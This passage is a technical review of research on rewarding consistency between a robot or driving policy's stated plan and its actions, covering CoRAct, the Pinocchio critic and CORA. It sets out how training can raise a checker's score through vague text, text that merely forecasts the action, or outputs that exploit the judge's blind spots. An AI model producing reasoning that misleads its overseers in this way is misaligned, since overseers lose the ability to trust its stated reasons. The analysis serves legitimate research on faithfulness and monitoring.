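The model that writes the plans stayed fixed, so the actions must have changed. The gripper result probably matters most in practice. Before this training, the gripper contradicted the plan three times in ten, and a gripper that stays open when it should close will drop the object. The position error, by contrast, was already only four millimetres.

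The waypoint error is less reliable evidence because it is measured on the model's own predicted image. Adding the waypoint reward to the movement reward cut the waypoint error by 81% but the position error by only 18%. The two errors needn't fall by similar amounts, but training may also have found actions for which the image model predicts the gripper in the right place when the real gripper would end up elsewhere. The image model learned only from demonstrated movements, so its predictions are likely to be least reliable for bad candidate actions. Running the same actions in the simulator and locating the gripper in the resulting images would show whether this happened.

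Task success rose much less than agreement:

| Version | VLABench (%) | RoboCasa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 39.2 | 68.6 |
| Plan with movement | 44.3 | 72.9 |
| Plan with movement and waypoint | 47.5 | 73.5 |
| Same plan, movement reward | 49.3 | 74.6 |
| Same plan, both rewards | 51.8 | 75.5 |

The total gain is 12.6 points on VLABench and 6.9 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Writing a plan at all accounts for about two thirds of the gain on each benchmark, and the two rewards add 4.3 points on VLABench and 2.0 on RoboCasa. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, but each VLABench figure comes from 500 attempts and each RoboCasa figure from 510. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 3 points, so chance could explain much of what the rewards appear to add. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the total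 gains.

CoRAct also beat the other policies in most comparisons, including tests with new objects and new kitchens. The two exceptions were on VLABench. With changed textures, it scored 30.0% against 32.2% for $\pi_0$, a policy that writes no plan, and on tasks that need common sense, it tied with another policy at 34.4%. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 17, 14 and 19 of 30 trials on three tasks, while the best competitor on each succeeded in 12, 10 and 17. The real-robot tests didn't include the same policy without the alignment rewards, so they don't show how much alignment contributed.

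### When the plan comes from the demonstration

During alignment training, a program, rather than the policy, produces the plan by computing it from the demonstrated motion. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left, the plan is "2 centimetres left", and a candidate that moves 2 centimetres left gets the highest movement reward. The reward would be the same if CoRAct compared the candidate directly with the demonstration, without a plan.

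The reward therefore partly repeats imitation, although it scores actions that the policy sampled and uses recordings that the frozen model never trained on. But each scene comes with only one plan. The small network receives both, so it could learn which noise suits the scene and ignore the plan. Fixing the text means that training has to change the action, but it doesn't ensure that the action changes because of the text.

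Zhang and colleagues do not report a simple control, which would train the same noise network without the plan as input. If agreement rose as much, giving the network the plan would have been unnecessary. The frozen decoder would still receive the plan, so this control would test only what the alignment stage adds. They also do not report a stronger form of training, which would pair each scene with several different plans and reward the arm for following whichever one it received, as in the example with two cups.

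### Plans corrected by another model

Plans that come from outside the policy offer better evidence. When the robot makes a mistake, it ends up in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and its own plans become unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol revise wrong plans on two VLABench tasks and gave the revised movement back to the policy. These are the success rates:

| | Insert flower (%) | Chemistry tube (%) |
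|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | 22 |
| Alignment only | 26 | 30 |
| Correction only | 52 | 40 |
| Both | 66 | 52 |

Alignment and correction together raised success by 42 points on the first task and 30 on the second. Correction alone added 28 and 18 points. Alignment added only 2 and 8 points alone, but 14 and 12 on top of correction. This would be expected if alignment helps the arm carry out its plan, since carrying out a bad plan more precisely has little benefit.

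The corrected plans did not come from a demonstration of the right motion, so imitation alone doesn't easily explain the gains of 14 and 12 points. The gains suggest that alignment made the arm follow its plan more closely, but the evidence is thin. If each figure comes from 50 trials, as elsewhere on this benchmark, the gains amount to seven and six extra successes.

The third row also shows that joint supervision had made the arm's actions depend considerably on its plan before any alignment training. Changing the plan more than doubled success on one task and nearly doubled it on the other. The driving models that ignored their rationales may have differed because a rationale such as "yield to the pedestrian" leaves most of the trajectory open, while a plan such as "move 2 centimetres left" specifies the motion almost exactly.

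### Plans without reasons

The same precision limits how useful CoRAct's plans are to an overseer. They state where the gripper will go but not the reasons, such as a hand in the way or a cup that is too full to tilt. On the real robot, the policy saves time by not writing its plan word by word. Instead, separate outputs predict the joint movements and the waypoint, and fixed rules assemble them into a plan.

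Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only reasoning that translates directly into movement, and they leave subgoals and longer plans to future work. Stated reasons for an action would be even harder to cover, because both rewards need a measurable target and the motion doesn't provide one for a reason. NVIDIA's matching rule has the same limitation.

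## Scoring every link from scene to action with a learned critic

A simple rule can compare the word "yield" with a trajectory, but it can't check whether the image contains a pedestrian or whether the stated reason fits the scene. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, the critic Pinocchio, to make those judgments and used its scores as a reward. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of the resulting policy's outputs passed every check, up from 27.7% after supervised training. Both percentages come from Google's Gemini, which also labelled the critic's training data.

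### Better driving with the same text

The project began with the 200-scene comparison of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, in which the driving often improved although the text did not. Foutter and colleagues drew the scenes from a benchmark of unusual driving situations and gave both versions identical inputs. An annotator sorted each pair of traces into one of six categories, four for text that had changed (better, worse, equally poor or equally plausible) and two for text that had not (right or wrong). The researchers also measured how far each trajectory was from the human driver's, along the road and across it.

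If the driving improves while the text stays the same, the motion may still depend on the text. "Yield to the pedestrian" leaves most details of the braking unspecified, so the policy may have learned to carry out the same sentence better.

Repeating this comparison with the two public models would be difficult because they differ in more than post-training, although Manalu and colleagues describe that as the only difference. NVIDIA built Alpamayo 1.5 on a newer base model, Cosmos-Reason2, and lists three million reasoning traces in its training data, compared with the 700,000 labelled segments in the original paper. Reinforcement learning is therefore only one of several possible causes of any difference between the models.

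### The five links

Foutter and colleagues trained their own planner to write a trace in three parts: a description of the scene, a reason, and a manoeuvre from a closed list. It then outputs 24 waypoints, one for each quarter of a second. They check five links between these outputs:

| Link | Example of a failure at a crossing |
|---|---|
| Image to description | The description mentions a red light that isn't there |
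| Description to reason | The description has an empty crossing, but the reason cites a pedestrian |
| Reason to manoeuvre | The reason is a pedestrian with right of way, but the manoeuvre is to hold speed |
| Manoeuvre to waypoints | The manoeuvre is "yield", but the path doesn't slow down |
| Reason to waypoints | The reason says the car is braking to a halt, but its speed stays constant |

The first link tests grounding and the last two test agreement. NVIDIA's matching rule covers roughly the fourth.

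Write $R(u,v)$ for the verdict on the link from $u$ to $v$, which is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if not. The score for a whole output is the product over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of five links:

$$F = \prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} R(u,v).$$

A single broken link makes the product 0.

The labels for the second link don't quite match its definition. The published instructions tell Gemini to compare the reason with the camera image and ignore the description, so the labels measure grounding a second time. They should still catch contradictions between the description and the reason, because the two can't both be true of the same image. But an output passes if both are true and the reason doesn't follow from the description.

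### Why a perfect score isn't enough

Foutter and colleagues state that passing every check is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to reflect how the policy chose its action. It is necessary if we assume that a faithful policy derives each part correctly from the one before. No part would then contradict the one before it, so a broken link shows that the policy departed from this process somewhere.

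A policy can get a perfect score even if its stated reasoning has no effect on its actions. It might pick its waypoints from the image alone, work out which manoeuvre they amount to, find a true reason that fits, and then write everything in the usual order. A second policy might produce the same outputs in every scene but derive its waypoints from its text. The checks use only the image and the outputs, so they give both policies the same score. Replacing the text would change only the second policy's course.

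A policy's actions can depend on its reasoning trace without earning a perfect score. For example, a car that slows only because its trace says "stop", but never stops, depends on the trace and still fails the link from manoeuvre to waypoints.

### Turning the links into a reward

The training problem starts as a constrained one. The policy should drive as much like the human as possible while keeping every link consistent most of the time:

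$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\text{ADE}(a, a^*)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(u,v)\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon_{u,v} \;\text{ for each link.}$$

Here $\epsilon_{u,v}$ is the tolerated rate of inconsistency. Nobody knows the true verdicts during training, so the critic supplies $c(u,v)$, its estimated probability that the link is consistent. Taking logarithms and turning the constraints into penalties gives

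$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\text{ADE}(a, a^*) + \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v)\Big].$$

Foutter and colleagues use fixed weights $\lambda$, so the training doesn't guarantee any particular level of consistency. A full solution, which they leave for later, would keep adjusting the weights until the policy met every constraint. They also add a format reward of 1 for well-formed output and −10 for anything else.

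Unlike the product, the sum of logarithms gives partial credit, so a trace with one broken link scores better than a trace with four. It also penalises a trace heavily when the critic is confident that a link is inconsistent. With equal weights, a fall in one link's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the score by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, as much as an extra 2.2 metres of average path error.

This example returns to the crossing, with a pedestrian on it and a human driver who stopped. The scores below are invented. The critic gives 0.95 to each link that holds and 0.05 to each that fails. Stopping has an ADE of 0.5 metres, and driving on has an ADE of 10 metres. The table omits the format reward because it is the same for all five rollouts.

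| Text | Motion | Failed links | Critic | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is crossing, so yield | Stops | None | −0.3 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| The light is red, so stop | Stops | Two | −6.1 | −6.6 | +3.3 |
| The crossing is empty, so hold speed | Drives on | Two | −6.1 | −16.1 | −6.2 |
| A pedestrian is crossing, so yield | Drives on | Two | −6.1 | −16.1 | −6.2 |
| A residential street with lane markings, so hold speed | Drives on | None | −0.3 | −10.3 | −0.3 |

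The critic penalizes the rollout with the imaginary red light, which neither the match reward nor a reward based only on driving would do. That rollout still has a positive advantage here, but only because three of the others drive into the pedestrian.

The last row is more worrying for an overseer. Its text never mentions the pedestrian, but everything in it is true. Gemini is instructed to check whether the objects in the text are in the image, but not whether the text omits something important. Such an output can pass all five checks, and then only the distance from the human driver's path counts against it.

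### Training Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues built a set of 40,000 outputs for the critic to learn from, in four equal parts:

- Traces that Gemini had written for human driving and that the planner had not seen in training.
- The supervised planner's own outputs, with whatever mistakes it naturally makes.
- Traces with one part replaced by the same part from another scene.
- Traces into which Gemini had introduced a single subtle error, such as turning a crossing vehicle into a parked one.

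Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every link, using the text, the forward camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. To check its labels, four people judged the same 100 traces. Gemini agreed with the human majority 87% of the time on each of the first two links, 95% on the link from reason to manoeuvre, and 88% on the two links to the waypoints.

Those figures exclude the 5 to 10 traces per link on which the four annotators split two against two. The annotators found the first link hardest to judge. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged only 0.475 across pairs, and one annotator's kappa with the other three was about 0.26. On the second link, Gemini's agreement with three of the four annotators was lower than the agreement between any two annotators.

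The overall verdict is probably less reliable than the verdict on any one link. If Gemini's errors were independent, all five of its labels would match the human majority on only about 56% of traces. The errors probably cluster in the same traces, which would raise that figure.

Pinocchio is Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer "consistent" or "inconsistent" for one link at a time. On 250 held-out annotations, its balanced accuracy was 0.87. This is the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent cases, so a critic that always answered "consistent" would score 0.5. The lowest scores were 0.81 for the first link and 0.78 for the second. All of these scores measure agreement with Gemini's labels, so they don't account for errors in those labels.

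### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained several versions of the planner with GRPO on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. All started from the same supervised model and differed only in their reward. The ADE version's only reward was for low ADE. In the version with a model judge, an off-the-shelf copy of Qwen3-VL-4B graded each output from 0 to 5 against a reference trace and path, using NVIDIA's rubric. Gemini then judged the outputs of every version on the German scenes:

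| Reward | ADE (m) | All links (%) | Image to description | Description to reason | Reason to manoeuvre | Manoeuvre to waypoints | Reason to waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| ADE | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Model judge | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| ADE-Reason | 5.546 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
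| ADE-Swap | 4.196 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

The ADE reward raised full consistency by almost 16 points, although it has no term for the text. Most of the improvement was in the two links to the waypoints, and grounding barely changed. The supervised planner's paths were on average six metres from the human driver's, so many probably failed to carry out any sensible plan, whereas better paths fit the existing text more often.

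Pinocchio did best on those two links. It scored 12 points higher than the ADE reward on the link from reason to waypoints, but its ADE was about 15 centimetres worse. Part of that gain could have come from vaguer text. Gemini's instructions are to count a reason as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about the motion, so "proceed with care" is less likely to be marked inconsistent than "brake to a halt". Counting specific claims before and after training would show how much of the gain came from vaguer text.

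The model judge did better than Pinocchio on grounding, by almost eight points on the first link. Foutter and colleagues attribute this to the critic's weaker accuracy on those links. The model judge also had a reference description to compare with, while Pinocchio had to find errors from the image. A true description may matter more to an overseer than a close match between text and path, because the overseer can already see the path. The two rewards have different strengths, so a natural next experiment would be to combine them.

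Pinocchio's lead over the model judge was 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 points on about 15,000 held-out American scenes (64.8% against 62.4%). With this many scenes, chance in which scenes were chosen can't explain either difference, but randomness in training might. Foutter and colleagues evaluated one final checkpoint per reward, and a second run with the same reward could score differently. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a language model with the same reward three times and found that the runs differed more from one another than different rewards did. Their model decided when to speak in a group conversation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to driving. Randomness in training is much less likely to explain the 18-point lead over the ADE reward.

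### Two rewards for text that matters

Of the rewards, ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap came closest to measuring how much the policy's waypoints depend on its trace. Both compare the probability the policy assigns to its own waypoints $\hat a$ with and without its own trace.

ADE-Reason removes the trace entirely:

$$r_{\text{reason}} = \tanh\big(10\,[\log p(\hat a \mid o, z) - \log p(\hat a \mid o)]\big).$$

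The idea comes from *RLPR* (2025), which rewards a language model's reasoning when it makes the reference answer more probable. ADE-Reason uses the policy's own answer instead, so it rewards text equally for raising the policy's confidence in a good path or a bad one.

The reward is also poorly scaled, so it barely separates traces that help slightly from traces that help a great deal. The logarithms add up over 24 waypoints, and a trace that makes each waypoint just 1% more probable already brings the reward to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.

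The policy also probably never ran without a trace in training, so removing the trace could make its waypoints less probable regardless of what the trace said. Mendi and Bent ran into this problem when they gave their model a bonus if finishing its reasoning led to a different decision than cutting it short. The bonus didn't increase the model's dependence on its reasoning. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the apparent dependence was on the reasoning's format rather than its content.

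ADE-Swap controls for this by replacing the trace with one that calls for a different manoeuvre:

$$r_{\text{swap}} = \tanh\Big(10\,\Big[\,p(\hat a \mid o, z) - \tfrac15\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(\hat a \mid o, \tilde z_k)\Big]\Big).$$

Each $\tilde z_k$ is a reason and manoeuvre from another output, and $p$ is the geometric mean of the waypoint probabilities. The reward is 0 if the policy ignores its text, and 0.46 if it gives its path an average probability of 0.20 with its own text and 0.15 with the replacements.

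ADE-Reason ended up slightly less consistent than the supervised model, and ADE-Swap was almost the same as the ADE reward alone. These results are hard to interpret because both names imply that the reward includes ADE, but the published formulas have no ADE term. ADE-Swap's accurate driving suggests that its reward did include one, since a model's confidence in its own path gives no information about the human driver's path. ADE-Reason's poor driving suggests that its reward had no ADE term, or that its other term interfered.

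Consistency is also the wrong measure for ADE-Swap, which rewards a policy for depending on its text. That dependence can increase without the policy passing more of the five checks. Manalu and colleagues edited the traces of other driving models, but Foutter and colleagues don't report doing this with any of their planners, so ADE-Swap may have increased dependence without anyone noticing.

### Hazards painted into the road

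Consistent reasoning might matter most in rare situations that the training data hardly covers. To test this, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add one hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a car driving the wrong way. Each policy responded to each scene with and without the hazard.

Gemini compared the two responses and gave separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the text, the path, and how well the text and path matched each other and the hazard. It wasn't given a description of the hazard, so it had to identify the hazard by comparing the images. Only a score of 2 counted as a success. The text scored 2 if it identified the hazard and stated a sensible reaction, and the path scored 2 if it showed a clear change in a sensible direction, such as braking or steering away.

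The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Policy | Text | Path | Both fit the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Model judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| ADE | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Every percentage for the first three policies corresponds to a whole number of scenes out of 66, so each scene contributed one response. Alpamayo's percentages fit only a total of 65 scenes. One scene may be missing because Gemini could answer "unknown" when it couldn't identify the change.

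The paper's claim of a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is therefore based on five successful scenes against three. If the two policies were equally good, Pinocchio's planner would still get five or more of the eight successes by chance over a third of the time. The difference in paths is less likely to be chance, since Pinocchio's planner changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes and Alpamayo in 10. But the ADE version also did so in 16 scenes, so this advantage over Alpamayo may have little to do with the critic.

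Alpamayo may also have been at a disadvantage. NVIDIA trained it on four frames from each of four cameras and says it tested the model only in that setting. The painted hazard was in the forward camera image. If Alpamayo's other images still showed a clear road, it received conflicting evidence about the hazard.

In at least nine scenes, Pinocchio's planner changed its path appropriately although its text didn't earn full marks. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs of the same policy, and running each unedited scene twice would show how common that is. Foutter and colleagues call the test a directional signal, not a measure of driving competence. They note that none of the policies had trained on AI-generated images and acknowledge that all the scores are low.

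### Gemini's many roles

Gemini labelled the critic's training data, introduced errors into a quarter of the critic's examples and judged the final results. It also wrote the traces for the planner's supervised training, painted the hazards and judged the responses to them. When it wrote the traces, it had access to the path the human driver went on to take, but was instructed not to mention that path in the reason. Peng and colleagues found that a similar instruction didn't stop a language model from being guided by the answer.

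*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can give inflated scores to a model trained on data from a related model. Every version of the planner learned from Gemini's traces, so that part of the bias should affect all of them. Pinocchio's planner had a further advantage because its reward was trained to predict the same judge's verdicts. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of sentence, Pinocchio learns to accept it, the planner learns to write it, and the final score goes up. The model-judge reward was more weakly connected to Gemini, through the reference traces Gemini had written, and the ADE reward had no connection to it.

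Gemini's agreement with people was measured on 100 traces from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't settle how accurately Gemini judges the planner's traces after training. Reinforcement learning can push the planner towards outputs that Gemini wrongly scores highly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that errors in Gemini's judgments pass directly into the reward. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the supervised model, so only the rewards limit how far the text can change.

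It would help to collect new human judgments by having people compare outputs from each version without knowing which reward produced them. About 120 traces per version would usually be enough to detect an 18-point gap between Pinocchio and the ADE reward. Detecting the 3.9-point gap between Pinocchio and the model judge would take about 2,500 traces per version, so a second automatic judge from a different company might be more practical for that comparison.

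### One decision at a time

All of these tests are *open-loop*: the planner predicts a path from a recorded scene, and its prediction doesn't affect what happens next. When NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo, it wrote that open-loop evaluation was no longer sufficient for this kind of model. Foutter and colleagues name a closed-loop simulator as an important next step.

A closed-loop test would produce a sequence of traces, but the five links only connect the parts of one output and don't compare it with the next. A policy could output "yield to the pedestrian" while slowing the car, then "the road is clear" half a second later while speeding up. If a van has briefly hidden the pedestrian by then, both outputs could pass every check.

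## How agreement can rise without the text guiding the action

A consistency reward can raise agreement by changing the text, the motion or both, as in the example of the robot arm and the two cups. The policy gradient determines which changes first.

### Where the gradient goes

Let $R(z,a)$ be 1 if the action carries out the trace and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average reward by following its gradient:

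$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[A(z,a)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid o) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid z, o)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $A$ is the advantage. The first term in the inner brackets changes the text the policy generates, and the second changes the action it takes given that text. The same advantage multiplies both terms.

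Suppose that in some scene a driving policy writes "brake" half the time and "proceed" the other half, but brakes with probability 0.3 and proceeds with probability 0.7 regardless of what it wrote. If the reward is 1 when the text matches the action and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.5, so a match has an advantage of +0.5 and a mismatch has an advantage of −0.5.

| Text | Action | Share of rollouts | Advantage |
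|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake" | Brakes | 15% | +0.5 |
| "Brake" | Proceeds | 35% | −0.5 |
| "Proceed" | Brakes | 15% | −0.5 |
| "Proceed" | Proceeds | 35% | +0.5 |

Weighted by share, the advantages sum to −0.10 for writing "brake" and +0.10 for writing "proceed". For both actions they sum to zero, so the first updates change only the text. If $q$ is the probability of writing "brake", agreement is

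$$0.3q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q,$$

which rises from 50% at $q = 0.5$ to 70% at $q = 0$. The car still brakes 30% of the time, and replacing its text would still change nothing. Agreement has gained 20 points while dependence has stayed at zero.

Agreement can rise above 70%. Once "proceed" is the more common text, braking produces a mismatch more often than a match, so training starts to discourage braking too. With no other reward or penalty, the policy would end up always writing "proceed" and never braking. Its agreement would be 100%, but its text would still have no influence on its actions, and it would drive worse than before. A reward for good driving or a penalty for drifting from the original policy works against this.

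### When the action can respond to the text

The example assumes a car that can't learn to treat the two texts differently. If it can, the same reward also encourages dependence. Write $b_1$ for the probability of braking after "brake" and $b_0$ for the probability of braking after "proceed". Agreement is then $q b_1 + (1-q)(1-b_0)$, with slopes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q} = b_1 + b_0 - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b_1} = q, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b_0} = -(1-q).$$

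At the starting point these are −0.4, 0.5 and −0.5. Agreement therefore rises if the policy writes "brake" less often, brakes more often after writing it, and brakes less often after writing "proceed". If the policy can adjust all three equally easily (on a log-odds scale), then by the time agreement reaches 80% it writes "brake" about 26% of the time. It brakes 56% of the time after "brake" and 12% of the time after "proceed", so the text now partly predicts the motion and partly causes it.

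The outcome depends on whether the policy's text or its actions change faster. The slope for $b_1$ is $q$, so the less often the policy writes "brake", the less it learns about braking after that word. If the text changes quickly, "brake" may disappear before the policy has learned to brake after writing it.

Some designs favour changing the text over changing the action. NVIDIA's consistency reward, for example, doesn't adjust the decoder that drives the car. *TacitVLA* (2026) goes further: to save time, its policy generates text while it acts. The action decoder has no access to the current step's text, so any agreement between text and action within that step comes from their shared internal state.

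### Five ways to a higher score

Agreement can rise in at least five ways:

| What changes | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| The action follows the text | Replacing the text changes the motion in the stated direction |
| The text forecasts the action | The wording shifts towards what the policy already did, and replacing it changes nothing |
| The text becomes vague or generic | The text names fewer manoeuvres and objects, and a reader can predict less of the path from it |
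| The output fits the checker's blind spots | The training score rises, but scores from people or a different checker don't |
| Text and action separately approach the human driver's decision | Both become more accurate, and replacing the text changes nothing |

Agreement can rise without any consistency reward if the text and the motion each get better at matching the human driver's choice. Suppose the policy chooses between two manoeuvres. If its text and its motion each match the driver's choice 70% of the time, independently of each other, they agree 58% of the time. If training raises both to 90%, they agree 82% of the time, although neither affects the other. NVIDIA's gain from 0.62 to 0.85 was about as large, and that run also rewarded the text for matching labels based on the human's driving. The size of the gain therefore can't show that the motion had begun to follow the text.

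A researcher could narrow down the explanation without any new driving by comparing the new text for each scene with the old motion, using outputs saved before and after training. In the first braking example, the new text matches the old motion 70% of the time, up from 50% for the old text, so the text has moved towards the motion. If only the motion had changed, the figure would have stayed at 50%. Text that had moved closer to the human driver's decision would also match the old motion more often, so this comparison can't distinguish that improvement from text that has learned to forecast the policy's motion.

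### What each method leaves open

| Method | Forecasting | Vagueness | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen text (CoRAct) | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Rule matcher (NVIDIA) | Open | Partly open | Open |
| Learned critic (Pinocchio) | Open | Open | Open |
| Reward tied to a reference trace | Discouraged | Partly open | Open |

In CoRAct, Zhang and colleagues froze the model that writes the plan, so training can't raise agreement by teaching that model to forecast the action or write vaguer plans. CoRAct's predicted images may still be a blind spot.

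NVIDIA's rule does not check the stated reason, and it gives no reward for a trace without a recognisable decision. A policy therefore can't earn reward with empty text, but it still can by stating a broad decision. A policy that learns to predict its own manoeuvre also scores as well as one that uses its text to choose the manoeuvre.

The critic, Gemini, checks more of the output, but Foutter and colleagues instructed it to reject the link from reason to manoeuvre only if the two unambiguously contradict each other, and to accept a compatible reason even if it is brief or imprecise. That may be why this link already passed 95% of the time before reinforcement learning. Even with a perfect score, the text could be predicting the action rather than guiding it.

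A reward tied to a reference trace works differently, because the reference describes what the human driver did. If the human stopped for a pedestrian and the policy is about to drive past, text that accurately forecasts the policy's motion loses points. This reward therefore discourages forecasting in scenes where the policy drives badly. But it doesn't make the motion follow the text, and agreement fell to 0.53 when NVIDIA used its reasoning grade as the only reward.

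ADE-Swap compares the path's probability under the policy's own text with its probability under swapped text. This also prevents the policy from raising its score with text that only forecasts the path, because swapping text that the policy ignores does not change the path's probability. Training could still raise the score by making the path less likely after the swapped text, without making the policy follow the manoeuvre that the swapped text describes.

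### A forecast is not a cause

Text that only forecasts the motion can still be useful. Suppose a car meets two kinds of scene equally often, and brakes 30% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A consistency reward would train it to write "proceed" in the first and "brake" in the second, so the text would match the action 80% of the time. Someone who sees only the text could then estimate the chance of braking as 30% after "proceed" and 90% after "brake". Without the text, they would estimate 60% for every scene.

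The forecast gives much less information about why the car acts than about what it will do, since a false reason can accompany an equally good forecast. Rewriting the forecast also doesn't steer the car. In the first kind of scene, changing "proceed" to "brake" leaves the chance of braking at 30%.

The reward also favours naming the most likely manoeuvre over stating the odds honestly. Suppose a car fails to yield on 5% of its approaches to a crossing, and its text has no influence on its driving. The policy then gets the most reward by writing "yield" every time. Agreement is 95%, but the text gives no warning of the failures. A monitor that compares the text with the planned path would still catch them.

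*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. It calls a chain of thought $C$ *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer $A$, so that $H(A \mid C)$ is low. The chain is *complete* if the prompt $P$ adds almost no further information about the answer, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. It is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer, which corresponds to dependence. A chain that forecasts the answer well can be sufficient even if changing it would not change the answer.

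They estimate sufficiency by measuring how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading the trace. A similar measurement would help detect vague driving text, because a separate model would be less certain of the path after reading "proceed with care" than after reading "stop before the crossing".

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a speaker model writes a reasoning trace, the system cuts it short, and several listener models continue it to an answer. The reward depends on the listeners' answers. The hypothesis is that reasoning others can follow will be more faithful. A listener's success shows that the trace contains useful information, but the speaker might have reached its own answer without using that information.

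### Inconsistency when only the answer counts

The best record of how agreement changes during training comes from models that answer questions about images. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four Qwen models with two to seven billion parameters on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, rewarding correct answers and the right format. They collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training and had GPT-5 compare the conclusion of each trace with the final answer. A response counted as inconsistent if the two differed or if the trace reached no conclusion.

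Inconsistency between trace and answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. It was lower on spatial questions, which the models could often answer directly from the image, than on mathematics and puzzles. When the two disagreed, the answer was more often correct, as one would expect if the reward improves the answer without the model using the text to reach it. The smallest model got 51.1% of one puzzle test right even though GPT-5 classified all its traces as inconsistent.

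Cao and colleagues then trained a small classifier to estimate whether a trace supports the answer, and used the estimate as a reward. The classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels 87% of the time overall and 81% on mathematics. It receives the question, the trace and the answer, but not the image, so a trace that misdescribes the image can still earn the full reward if it supports the answer.

Their method, CORA, normalises the task reward and the consistency reward separately within each group of rollouts before combining them. This keeps variation in consistency from dominating when the answers in a group are nearly all right or all wrong. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including a version that simply adds the rewards:

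| Benchmark | Accuracy, no consistency reward (%) | Accuracy, CORA (%) | Accuracy, rewards added (%) | Inconsistent, no consistency reward (%) | Inconsistent, CORA (%) | Inconsistent, rewards added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| MathVision | 13.0 | 17.0 | 14.1 | 15.8 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| MathVista | 67.9 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 16.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
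| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

CORA improved both measures on every benchmark for this model. Across all four models, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15. The exceptions were mostly in the smaller models. On MathVision, the two-billion-parameter model's inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8% and its accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write traces with too little content for the reward to improve.

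Adding the rewards nearly eliminated inconsistency on three benchmarks, but accuracy on two of those fell slightly below the level without any consistency reward. On CVBench, using GPT-4o-mini as the consistency judge similarly cut inconsistency to 6.0%, below CORA's 7.4%, but accuracy fell to 75.3% and more of the responses were both consistent and wrong.

On PuzzleVQA, the share of responses with a correct answer but an inconsistent reasoning trace fell from 12.9% to 2.9%, while accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. The simplest explanation is that the model kept most of its correct answers and learned to write traces that led to them. The answers may also have come to depend on the better traces, which would give the same totals.

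On MathVision, by contrast, the share of responses whose trace and answer agreed rose from 39.3% to 69.2%, and nearly four fifths of that increase consisted of wrong answers. These figures imply inconsistency rates of 60.7% before and 30.8% after, much higher than those in the table above. The table leaves out responses that the judge couldn't evaluate, which may explain the difference. If so, part of the rise in agreement came from producing traces and answers that the judge could evaluate.

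In several published examples, the answer stays the same and only the trace changes. In one, the model had to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. Before CORA, it wrote that the cone looked smaller, concluded that the trailer was closer, and then gave the correct answer, "traffic cone". Afterwards, it again wrote that the cone looked smaller, but concluded that the cone was closer and gave the same answer. Cao and colleagues present such changes as better alignment between observation, reasoning and answer, but this one also looks like the model learning to write text that leads up to the answer it was already giving.

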